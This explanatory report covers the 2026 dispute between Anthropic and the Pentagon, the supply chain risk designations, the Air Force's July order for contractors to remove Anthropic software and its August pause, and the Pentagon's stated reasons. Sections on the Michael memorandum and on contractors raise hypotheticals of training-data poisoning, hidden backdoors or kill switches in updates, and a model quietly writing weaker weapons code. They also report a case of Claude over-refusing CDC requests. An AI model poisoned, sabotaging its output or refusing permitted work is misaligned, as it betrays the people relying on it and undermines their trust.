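# The US Air Force's 2026 order that contractors remove Anthropic software, and its reversal

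## How the Pentagon came to ban Anthropic

In July 2026 the US Air Force told many of the country's largest military contractors to remove software made by Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, from weapons and control systems by September 1. About a month later it told them to hold off on removing anything for now. Both messages came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over whether an AI supplier may limit how the military uses its model.

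Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that has learned patterns in language from very large amounts of text. Claude can answer questions and write documents and computer code. When it has access to other software, it can also carry out tasks with little human direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes and speaks publicly about the dangers of AI.

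### How Claude reached the military

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27. They usually used it through other companies' products. In November 2024, Axios reported in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, would offer Claude on one of its most strictly vetted systems, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to make them, so a later order to remove Claude required much more than closing accounts.

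From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users and announced that June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less often when given classified material, and handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain foreign languages better than ordinary Claude. By then the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had spent 18 months vetting the company and cleared it for Top Secret work.

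In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement directly with Anthropic. Anthropic described it as a two-year prototype deal worth up to $200 million, under which its engineers would build trial systems tuned on Pentagon data. Even the maximum was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), an NPR report, put at $14 billion.

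### The two limits and the "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that lists what they may not do with its models. The version for military users was looser than the public one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down over those two limits.

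Amodei defended them on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful AI model could automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

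His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that choose and attack targets with no human involvement, was mostly practical. He wrote that the country might one day need them but that current models were not reliable enough. He also said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work on the problem together.

The District Court noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy's two limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

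The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models on unclassified networks. (Hegseth announced the platform's launch with Google's Gemini on December 9, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication.) The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

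On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, and gave them 180 days, until July 8, to do so. He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the same memorandum, he asked for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. These two aims conflicted once the maker of a leading model refused the clause.

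Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the government initially judges what the law allows. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both. If so, the dispute was more about who would prevent these uses if the law or the policy changed than about any planned operation. Michael answered that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

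Military suppliers do not usually get a say in how the military uses their products. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told NPR that otherwise the Pentagon would be "negotiating use cases for every contract". Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lawful-use terms by late February, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines and was trying to get similar exclusions into a deal for classified systems. An Associated Press report carried by PBS described Anthropic as the last of its peers not on the military's new internal network.

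### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. By the account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not contest in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses. (News reports gave the deadline as 5:01.)

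Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei later pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated the company as a danger but its product as indispensable.

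On Thursday Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the changeover. The Pentagon had sent new wording that it presented as a compromise, but Anthropic complained that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Michael replied on X by calling Amodei a liar with a "God-complex".

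At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies that already depended on it, like the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced a ban on its dealings with military contractors and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

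After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum, dated Monday, March 2, arguing in essence that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. Negotiations had not quite stopped. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations under two statutes

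A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that using a supplier's product endangers national security. It lets the government exclude that supplier from contracts without the hearings and notices that normally precede a ban from federal work. Congress created this power with hostile foreign countries in mind, and Anthropic said that no government had ever publicly applied the label to an American company.

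The law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) that Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon on March 4, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different statute.

One was Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 because it was worried about tampered components in military networks. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary could sabotage a covered system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. Covered systems are national security systems, such as those for intelligence, for the command of forces or for equipment integral to a weapon. The Pentagon may exclude a risky supplier from contracts and subcontracts for those systems, and from supplying information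 technology that goes into them. It may not exclude the supplier from other agencies' work, and the law does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract.

Before using the power, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees.

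The other letter was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, which created two separate powers. Under the first, a council of officials from several agencies can recommend exclusion or removal orders, which the secretaries of defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence may then impose across the contracts in their areas. Wiley's lawyers found no such order against Anthropic. Hegseth used the second, Section 4713 of Title 41. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* allows the head of any executive agency to exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must normally recommend the step jointly, but the head may move faster to address "an urgent national security interest".

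Section 4713 covers far more kinds of product than Section 3252. It applies to "covered articles", which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says include information technology in general, cloud services, telecommunications, and any hardware, software or service with embedded information technology. An office assistant or a coding tool could be covered even if it had no connection to weapons. The Pentagon used Section 4713 to end its own contracts with Anthropic, start removing Claude from its systems and forbid other contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, according to a summary by federal appeals judges reported in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

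Because the Pentagon had used two statutes, Anthropic filed two lawsuits, both on March 9. Congress gave the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review FASCSA decisions, according to A&O Shearman (2026), another law firm. A company has 60 days from notice to petition that court, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Section 3252 has no such special route, so Anthropic challenged that designation, together with the Trump and Hegseth posts, in an ordinary federal trial court, the Northern District of California. Anthropic had not seen the full documents when it sued, and it received the Section 4713 determination itself on March 19, according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026). Each court could rule only on the designation before it. By April 8, the California judge had blocked the wider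 ban, but the D.C. Circuit had left the FASCSA designation in force, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

### What Hegseth announced and what the letters covered

In his February 27 post, Hegseth declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Taken literally, the post would have barred a manufacturer of both fighter jets and airliners from using Claude even to answer airline customers' emails, unless it gave up its military business. Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and provided Claude to defence users through its cloud, would also have had to choose between Anthropic and its military business.

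Neither statute gives a defence secretary that power. Anthropic said so the same evening in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), which told contractors that a designation under Section 3252 could affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the notice that arrived on March 4 matched this narrower reading and applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The removal order that the Pentagon's chief information officer then sent out was also limited to Pentagon contracts, but it covered those of all defence companies, not only contracts for national security systems. The jet maker would have to remove Claude from its fighter work but could keep using it for the airliners.

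The government's lawyers eventually conceded in court that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had no basis in statute. But the District Court found that Hegseth had still not rescinded it by late August. At a hearing in March, a government lawyer had declined to accept an order blocking that part of the post and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". The Pentagon can also choose which companies it hires, so it could have enforced the ban quietly by passing over those that kept dealing with Anthropic. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it to ask what the measures meant for them.

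Lawyers gave cautious advice for the same reason. In its March 2 alert, Mayer Brown told contractors that none of the available legal powers extended to purely commercial use, but that they should list that use anyway. By March 10, Mayer Brown (2026) expected the instruction to be narrower in practice. Government customers and prime contractors (the companies that contract directly with the government) might tell firms not to use Anthropic products in their work on covered contracts. That still left room for argument over what the firm had called indirect use, which fell between using Claude in a weapons program and using it in an unrelated commercial division. Indirect use meant use in functions that support a contractor's whole business, including its federal work.

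## What the Air Force told contractors in July and August 2026

A supply chain risk designation does not specify which software a contractor must delete, or by when. Those instructions came in stages, first from the Pentagon's chief information officer to the armed services, then in the Air Force's own order, and finally from Air Force offices to companies. At least six documents between March and August 2026 covered removing Anthropic's products. The last two were the mid-July letter to large contractors (the July instruction) and the August update that suspended it (the stand-by message).

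The public learned of all six from journalists. CBS News published the earliest in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, and a senior Pentagon official confirmed that it was authentic. The next three appear in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, by the trade publication Breaking Defense, which obtained copies of memos.

The evidence for the July instruction and the August stand-by message is weaker because it all comes from a single New York Times article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Times reporters saw a copy of the August message and quoted from it. They described the July letter without quoting it or saying they had seen it, so its exact wording is unknown.

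| Date (2026) | From | To | What it covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Kirsten Davies, Pentagon chief information officer | Senior military leaders | Anthropic products in all Pentagon systems and in contractors' Pentagon work | 180 days (September 2) |
| April 2 | Davies | The whole Pentagon | Almost the same text as in March | 180 days (September 29) |
| May 21 | Air Force | Not reported | Carrying out Davies's directive within the Air Force | None reported |
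| July 9 | Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) | AFRL's contractors | All Anthropic products and services anywhere in their systems | Report by August 1, remove by September 1 |
| Mid-July (the July instruction) | Air Force | Many of the largest military contractors | Anthropic products in software for weapons and control systems | September 1 |
| About mid-August (the stand-by message) | Air Force | The same large contractors | No removal for now of products that "interface with" Air Force systems and networks | None |

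### The Pentagon's two memos and their deadlines

Davies's first memo is dated March 6 (the government's court record gives March 5), and senior leaders across the military received it the following Monday. She wrote that Anthropic's AI "presents an unacceptable supply chain risk" in every Pentagon system and network, and gave commanders 180 days to remove it, including from systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Companies also had 180 days to stop using Anthropic products in work related to their Pentagon contracts.

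Davies also wrote that only she could grant exceptions, which meant the Air Force could not permanently excuse its own contractors without her agreement. According to CBS News, she would consider exceptions only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Applicants also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six-month phase-out, counted from February 27, would have ended on August 27. Davies counted 180 days from the date of her own memo, which gave September 2. On April 2, she issued another memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. According to Breaking Defense, an official website for reporting contractors' compliance gave the same date. The Pentagon had added 33 days to Hegseth's original limit, and nobody outside the Pentagon reported the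 new date until July.

The April memo repeats the March one almost word for word. The only important change Breaking Defense found is that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", though she still required removal. According to Wiley's lawyers, a California judge's injunction against one of the two designations also took effect on April 2. The Pentagon may have reissued the order so that it no longer depended on a finding the judge had told it not to enforce. That would explain both the missing phrase and the new 180-day period, but it is a guess based on the timing, and Breaking Defense reported no official explanation.

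### From the Air Force to its research laboratory

The Air Force issued its own order on May 21, seven weeks after Davies's April memo. The order was less than a page long and referred to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO", meaning Davies. Breaking Defense found no explanation for the delay and mentioned no separate Air Force deadline in the order.

Large contractors had probably heard something about the phase-out by then. While it was under way, Reuters reported, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that the Pentagon had ordered contractors, including major defence firms, to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic and to begin winding it down. That order was looser than a demand for removal by a fixed date, and Reuters may have been describing how companies received the March memo.

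Another seven weeks passed before AFRL, which runs the Air Force's research programmes, wrote to its contractors on July 9 to "formally notify" them of the Pentagon-wide requirement. AFRL asked them to find every use of Anthropic products in their systems, report it by August 1 and finish removing the products by September 1. A contractor that first heard of the requirement that day had 23 days to search and 54 days to remove everything, although Davies had allowed 180 days in April. Bureaucratic delays had taken up 98 of those days, and AFRL set its deadline 28 days before Davies's.

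AFRL gave two reasons for asking companies to finish by September 1 instead of September 29. It wanted "administrative processing time" so that it would not miss the Pentagon's deadline, and it wanted to leave room for a smooth transition and any contract changes. If a contract required a product that ran on Claude, the company could not just switch the product off. The two sides might have to agree on a replacement and on who would pay for it. AFRL asked companies to finish early partly to give its own contracting staff time for this work.

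Some contractors had heard earlier, and AFRL told those that had already replied to one of its contracting representatives to disregard the new notice. The September 1 date therefore seems to have been circulating before July 9, though Breaking Defense does not say when it first circulated or who chose it.

### The July instruction

The mid-July letter covered all the software that the large contractors used for weapons and control systems. A company that did not remove Anthropic products from that software by September 1 would risk all its Pentagon business, according to the Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article names only one recipient, Lockheed, whose spokesperson declined to discuss the letter directly.

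The threat was much broader than the demand. A company that used Claude in a single control program could have lost contracts for unrelated equipment, including equipment for the Army or the Navy. The Air Force does not award Army or Navy contracts, so it may have been relying on Davies's order, which bound contractors across the whole department, or threatening more than it could carry out alone. The article only paraphrases the warning, so it is also unclear whether the Air Force meant to cancel existing contracts or withhold new ones.

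It is unclear whether the AFRL memo and the July instruction were part of the same mailing. They had the same deadline and went out at most about a week apart. A journalist summarizing the AFRL memo in one sentence for general readers might also have described it as an order to remove Anthropic from weapons software.

The reported details fit two mailings better than one. AFRL wrote to its own contractors about everything in their systems, while the Times describes a letter from the Air Force to the largest manufacturers about weapons and control software. Breaking Defense quotes the AFRL memo at some length but mentions no threat to a company's other business, which would be an odd omission if the memo had contained one.

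Separate letters were also common that month. On July 15, Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) told contractors that requests were arriving from several sources at once, and that even offices within one agency were asking for different things by different dates. Large manufacturers often do research for AFRL as well, so some may have received both letters.

If there were two mailings, AFRL's reasons for choosing September 1 may not explain the date in the July instruction. That date could instead have come from Davies's first memo. If that memo was dated March 5, as in the court record, its 180 days ended on September 1, and the Air Force could have kept working to that deadline after the April memo replaced the first one. Nobody has reported that this happened, and AFRL said it chose September 1 to leave a margin before September 29.

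### How far each demand reached

The documents differed in scope, so a company could comply with one and still fall short of another. AFRL's memo was the widest. It covered "products or services provided by Anthropic" and by the company's subsidiaries and affiliates, anywhere in a contractor's systems. Read literally, that could include an accounts department's Claude subscription. By July, the Pentagon's ban applied only to work on defence contracts, so AFRL may have intended the same limit, but the passages that Breaking Defense quoted do not state it. Mayer Brown found that most requests to contractors covered only systems or work connected with the Pentagon, and that some arguably went further than the contracts required.

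The July instruction, as reported, concerned software for weapons and control systems, so it did not cover a contractor's accounts department. It is less clear whether it covered an engineer who uses Claude on the company's own network to write code for a missile's guidance system. Claude is not part of the missile, but it is arguably part of the software used to make it.

In August, the Air Force changed its wording again, referring to Anthropic products that "interface with" the systems and networks of the Department of the Air Force, which also includes the Space Force. A billing program that sends invoices to an Air Force network connects to it, but the engineer's coding assistant may never do so. On a strict reading, the stand-by message could therefore have suspended removal of the billing program, which the July instruction had not obviously covered, and left it unclear whether contractors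 still had to remove the coding assistant.

The Air Force probably did not intend that result. The Times presented the August message as a reversal of the July one, and a notice telling companies to disregard a recent order is usually meant to cover the whole order. But these companies were accountable to the government for what they told it about their use of Anthropic, so they had reason to care about the difference.

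### The stand-by message

The August message was probably sent in the middle of the month. The Times article gives no exact date, but it says in one place that the reversal came "within a month" of the July letter and in another that it came a month after. By mid-August, AFRL's August 1 reporting date had passed, but the September 1 deadline had not.

The Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and said that, for now, they were "not required to remove" Anthropic products of the kind described above from their inventory. It warned that the guidance could change again depending on the outcome of the litigation between Anthropic and the government.

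This was a fairly limited suspension. The quoted sentence is about products that a contractor already had, and it does not permit adopting new ones. It also does not release anyone from reporting where they used Anthropic's products. A company that had read the July instruction as a reason to stop buying Claude would have found little reason in the August wording to change its mind.

The stand-by message came from one military department, but the requirement to remove Anthropic software applied to the whole Pentagon. A Pentagon official told the Times that the new Air Force guidance was temporary and that the department-wide mandate was absolute. The guidance is consistent with the mandate if the Air Force had only dropped its own early deadline and was waiting to see what the courts did before September 29. The two are harder to reconcile if the Air Force meant its contractors to keep using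 Claude after that date, since Davies had reserved the power to grant exceptions. There is no report that she approved or objected to the August message.

The Air Force was no longer asking contractors to remove anything, but the Army and the Navy had not necessarily said the same to companies that also supplied them, and the Pentagon's deadline was about six weeks away. Some smaller suppliers had also signed forms written by their prime contractors, promising full removal by a fixed date. An Air Force message to the prime contractor did not automatically cancel that promise.

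### After August

Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept removing Anthropic's models from its own systems. On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on the military's classified systems had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). His figure covered the military's own use of AI, so it does not show how much Anthropic software remained inside contractors' companies, which the Air Force had told could leave it in place for now.

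The August guidance depended on litigation that then produced two opposite results. On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic and struck down the Section 3252 designation. The FASCSA designation stayed in force, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) noted a week later in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*. They advised companies to keep answering the government contract by contract, because requests still differed between contracting offices. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

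That ruling came four days before the Pentagon-wide deadline and was the kind of event the Air Force had warned might change its guidance. In response, lawyers at the law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

The stand-by message is the last known Air Force instruction to these contractors. No later message reviving the demand for removal or dropping it for good appears to have become public, but some contractors may have received one. The Air Force writes to contractors privately, and the companies that received the July and August messages have said very little about them.

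## The Pentagon's case for removal

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, made most of the case for removing Anthropic's software. He set it out in his March 2 memorandum and added to it in interviews, court declarations and Senate testimony. The Air Force was carrying out a Pentagon-wide order, and nobody has reported that it gave contractors separate reasons for the ban.

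### A question about the Maduro raid

Michael traced his alarm to early January, when US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this a routine inquiry, but that Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Claude was then the only AI model that the Pentagon had authorized for classified work. On the *All-In* podcast in March, Michael recalled thinking, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. He raised the worry with Hegseth, and called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders.

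Developers train language models to decline some requests, and a model can decline a legitimate one by mistake. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude that one of its executives had questioned.

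### The Michael memorandum

To show what a supplier could do to a model, Michael wrote in his memorandum that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the technology is opaque. A model consists of billions of numbers that its developer sets through training, and nobody can check how it will behave in every situation by reading them.

A supplier with bad intentions could therefore disable the model, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. It could also poison the training data so that the model learned harmful behaviour unknown to its users, or hide a weakness in a later version. Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

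Most of this would apply to any AI company, so Michael also had to explain why Anthropic was the hostile one. He wrote that the risk had grown during the contract talks from something "potentially manageable" into an unacceptable threat, and gave four reasons:

- Anthropic had insisted on terms of service that restricted the Pentagon more than the law did.
- It had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
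- It had used the negotiations for its own publicity and become increasingly hostile in the press.
- During active military operations, its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that an existing contract clearly allowed.

In a later court declaration, Michael explained what he meant by an approval role. He said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. His worry was understandable. In May he told senators that the Pentagon hoped to intercept Chinese hypersonic missiles within 90 seconds of launch as part of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, which would leave no time for a phone call. However, Anthropic was offering exceptions to its own limits, and the court found no evidence that it had sought any other control over operations.

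On March 17, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic answered that it only supplies the model and cannot change it or turn it off once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during a battle and addressed only the risk from updates.

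The worry about updates is harder to dismiss. Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* reports that Eric Hamilton, a Justice Department lawyer, suggested at a hearing in March that Anthropic might put a "kill switch" into a new version, though he could not confirm that it was able to. The Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it, but testers only see how a model responds to the situations they think of trying, so a well-hidden flaw might get through. This is true of every supplier's models, however, which weakens the Pentagon's argument, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

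The rest of the Pentagon's case was about trust. In comments quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails*, Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon official for AI policy, thought that Anthropic doubted the Pentagon would always use Claude appropriately, and that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would let it use Claude whenever it needed to. A military cannot wait for proof of sabotage before it stops relying on a supplier. But Hegseth had been ready to keep Anthropic if it signed the "any lawful use" clause by February 27, and a signature would not have prevented secret tampering.

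Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, raised another objection at a hearing on May 19 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). American forces had been using Claude in the war with Iran since February 28. Kelly asked how the Pentagon could leave Claude with troops in combat "one second longer" if it was really a sabotage risk. Michael replied that the Pentagon had stopped all updates and that the cloud provider had blocked access, so nobody could change the code during a battle. Kelly said this meant the existing code had been safe all along. Michael disagreed. He said Anthropic's restrictions "could still be built into the code" and that the military was avoiding the uses where they might matter.

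His answer helps explain the six-month phase-out, since a frozen model is a tolerable risk for a while. It also shows that the Pentagon could deal with the most dangerous form of tampering without removing Claude at once. Freezing would not have worked indefinitely, because the military would have been using an ageing model while its rivals adopted newer ones.

### Why the ban reached contractors

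Michael made his clearest public argument about contractors on the same podcast. He said he did not want Lockheed Martin using Anthropic's model "to design weapons for me" because the model might carry the company's policy bias (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*). He said Boeing could "have at it" if it wanted to use Claude for commercial jets, but he objected to its use for fighter jets because he did not trust what the model might produce.

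He was referring partly to Claude's constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave and that the company uses in training. On CNBC in March, Michael said that preferences "baked into the model" could "pollute the supply chain" and leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armor, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*.

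The best reason for telling contractors to remove Claude from their weapons and control software, as the Air Force did in July, is that the model could weaken the products they deliver. If its training has made it reluctant to help with weapons, Claude might give a weaker answer when an engineer asks it to write part of a missile's guidance code. The engineer may not notice, and the weakness could end up in the missile. Deleting Claude from the Pentagon's own networks would not prevent this, because the Pentagon would receive only the finished product.

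Anthropic's evidence that it could not interfere with Claude concerned models running on Pentagon systems. The commercial version, which many companies use, has safeguards that monitor activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. A contractor using that version therefore depends on Anthropic more directly than a military unit using Claude Gov on a classified network, which strengthens the case for removal. The harm would usually be smaller, though, because an engineer who meets a refusal can try another model or write the code by hand, while a soldier in combat may not have time to do either.

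The government's lawyers added that the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing powers would let it stop buying from Anthropic but would not adequately address the risk of Anthropic working as a subcontractor. The District Court noted that this concern did not appear in Michael's memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already appeared to cover risky subcontractors.

Contractors had a more basic reason to doubt the argument. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that the Section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. If Claude's preferences could spoil a weapon, the Pentagon should have wanted to stop that use as one of the first. The FASCSA designation covered more products, but that does not explain why the government was willing to allow this use under Section 3252.

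### The Raytheon comparison

According to the Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that Raytheon does not dictate how the military may use the missiles it makes. He said those decisions belong entirely to government officials, not company executives.

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither has similar power over the head of an AI company. This comparison does not depend on any theory about sabotage. On this view, Anthropic had good intentions, but another company might withhold a weapon because it opposed a war or wanted a higher price.

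Michael told the Senate committee that Anthropic's restrictions went well beyond surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reading from the contract then in force, he said it barred the military from using Claude to manage a battlefield, develop weapons or direct interceptions, and that it ruled out targeting an enemy's military infrastructure even in a war. "Those terms do not work for the warfighter," he said. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that these limits had not been public. Michael said non-disclosure agreements had kept him from showing senators the contract, but promised to try.

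If his description was accurate, the old contract did not suit a military that wanted AI throughout its operations. But by February, Anthropic was offering different terms. Pentagon officials told the Times that the company had presented 25 pages of restrictions, which the negotiations then reduced to two. Anthropic had probably already agreed to give up most of the limits Michael read out to senators.

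The Raytheon comparison is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy AI from someone else, which Amodei accepted it was free to do. But it doesn't support Hegseth's case for making Raytheon stop using Claude in its own engineering work, where the military still makes the decisions about firing a missile.

### Risk without sabotage

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, tried to separate the Pentagon's case from Michael's claims about hostility. On April 23, it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. As summarized in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the institute argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or place conditions on an important technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

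This is probably the most persuasive version of the Pentagon's case, because the risk would exist even if Anthropic were completely sincere. A commander planning an operation needs to know in advance that a tool will work. If its use depends on how a company interprets its own policy, the commander must either get an answer beforehand or prepare a substitute. The uncertainty makes this necessary even if the company always says yes. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote that once a company is deeply involved in national security work, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns.

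But almost every supplier can withhold something. A manufacturer can stop making spare parts, and a software company can refuse to renew a licence. Governments normally manage this risk through contracts and second suppliers, without labelling the company a security threat. The institute's argument is also hard to reconcile with Section 3252, because a condition written openly into a contract is neither sabotage nor subversion.

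The institute's argument supports removing Claude from the products contractors deliver more than it supports removing it from the offices where engineers design them. A targeting program that calls Claude whenever an analyst uses it could fail if Anthropic withdrew access, but code that Claude helped write last year would keep working.

### Depending on one supplier

Michael told a Times reporter in May that the Pentagon had made its own mistake by relying too heavily on a single AI company, even if it was one that seemed to be ahead of its competitors. Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", he said on the podcast, while other AI companies had been slower to send engineers to work alongside large customers. He said he needed "redundancy". After the Maduro raid he contacted OpenAI, and the Pentagon later brought in other suppliers.

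At the May hearing, he told senators that the Pentagon had gone from one such partnership to seven. He said he would have wanted several suppliers "independent of Anthropic", because the ranking of the best models changes every few months. He added that companies had different strengths, and that Google, for example, might be better suited to robotics because it had so much video to learn from.

Few people would dispute that the Pentagon should avoid depending on one AI supplier, but it does not follow that it should remove one, which leaves it with fewer options. As Peters said at the hearing, "We need everybody on the table." The argument is weaker still for contractors that already use several models. Lockheed's spokesperson told the Times that the company expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on one language model for any part of its work. Removal was therefore less disruptive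 for Lockheed, but the company also did not have the problem Michael was trying to fix.

### A temporary pause and an absolute mandate

A Pentagon official told the Times that the Air Force's stand-by message meant only a temporary pause and that the removal mandate was absolute.

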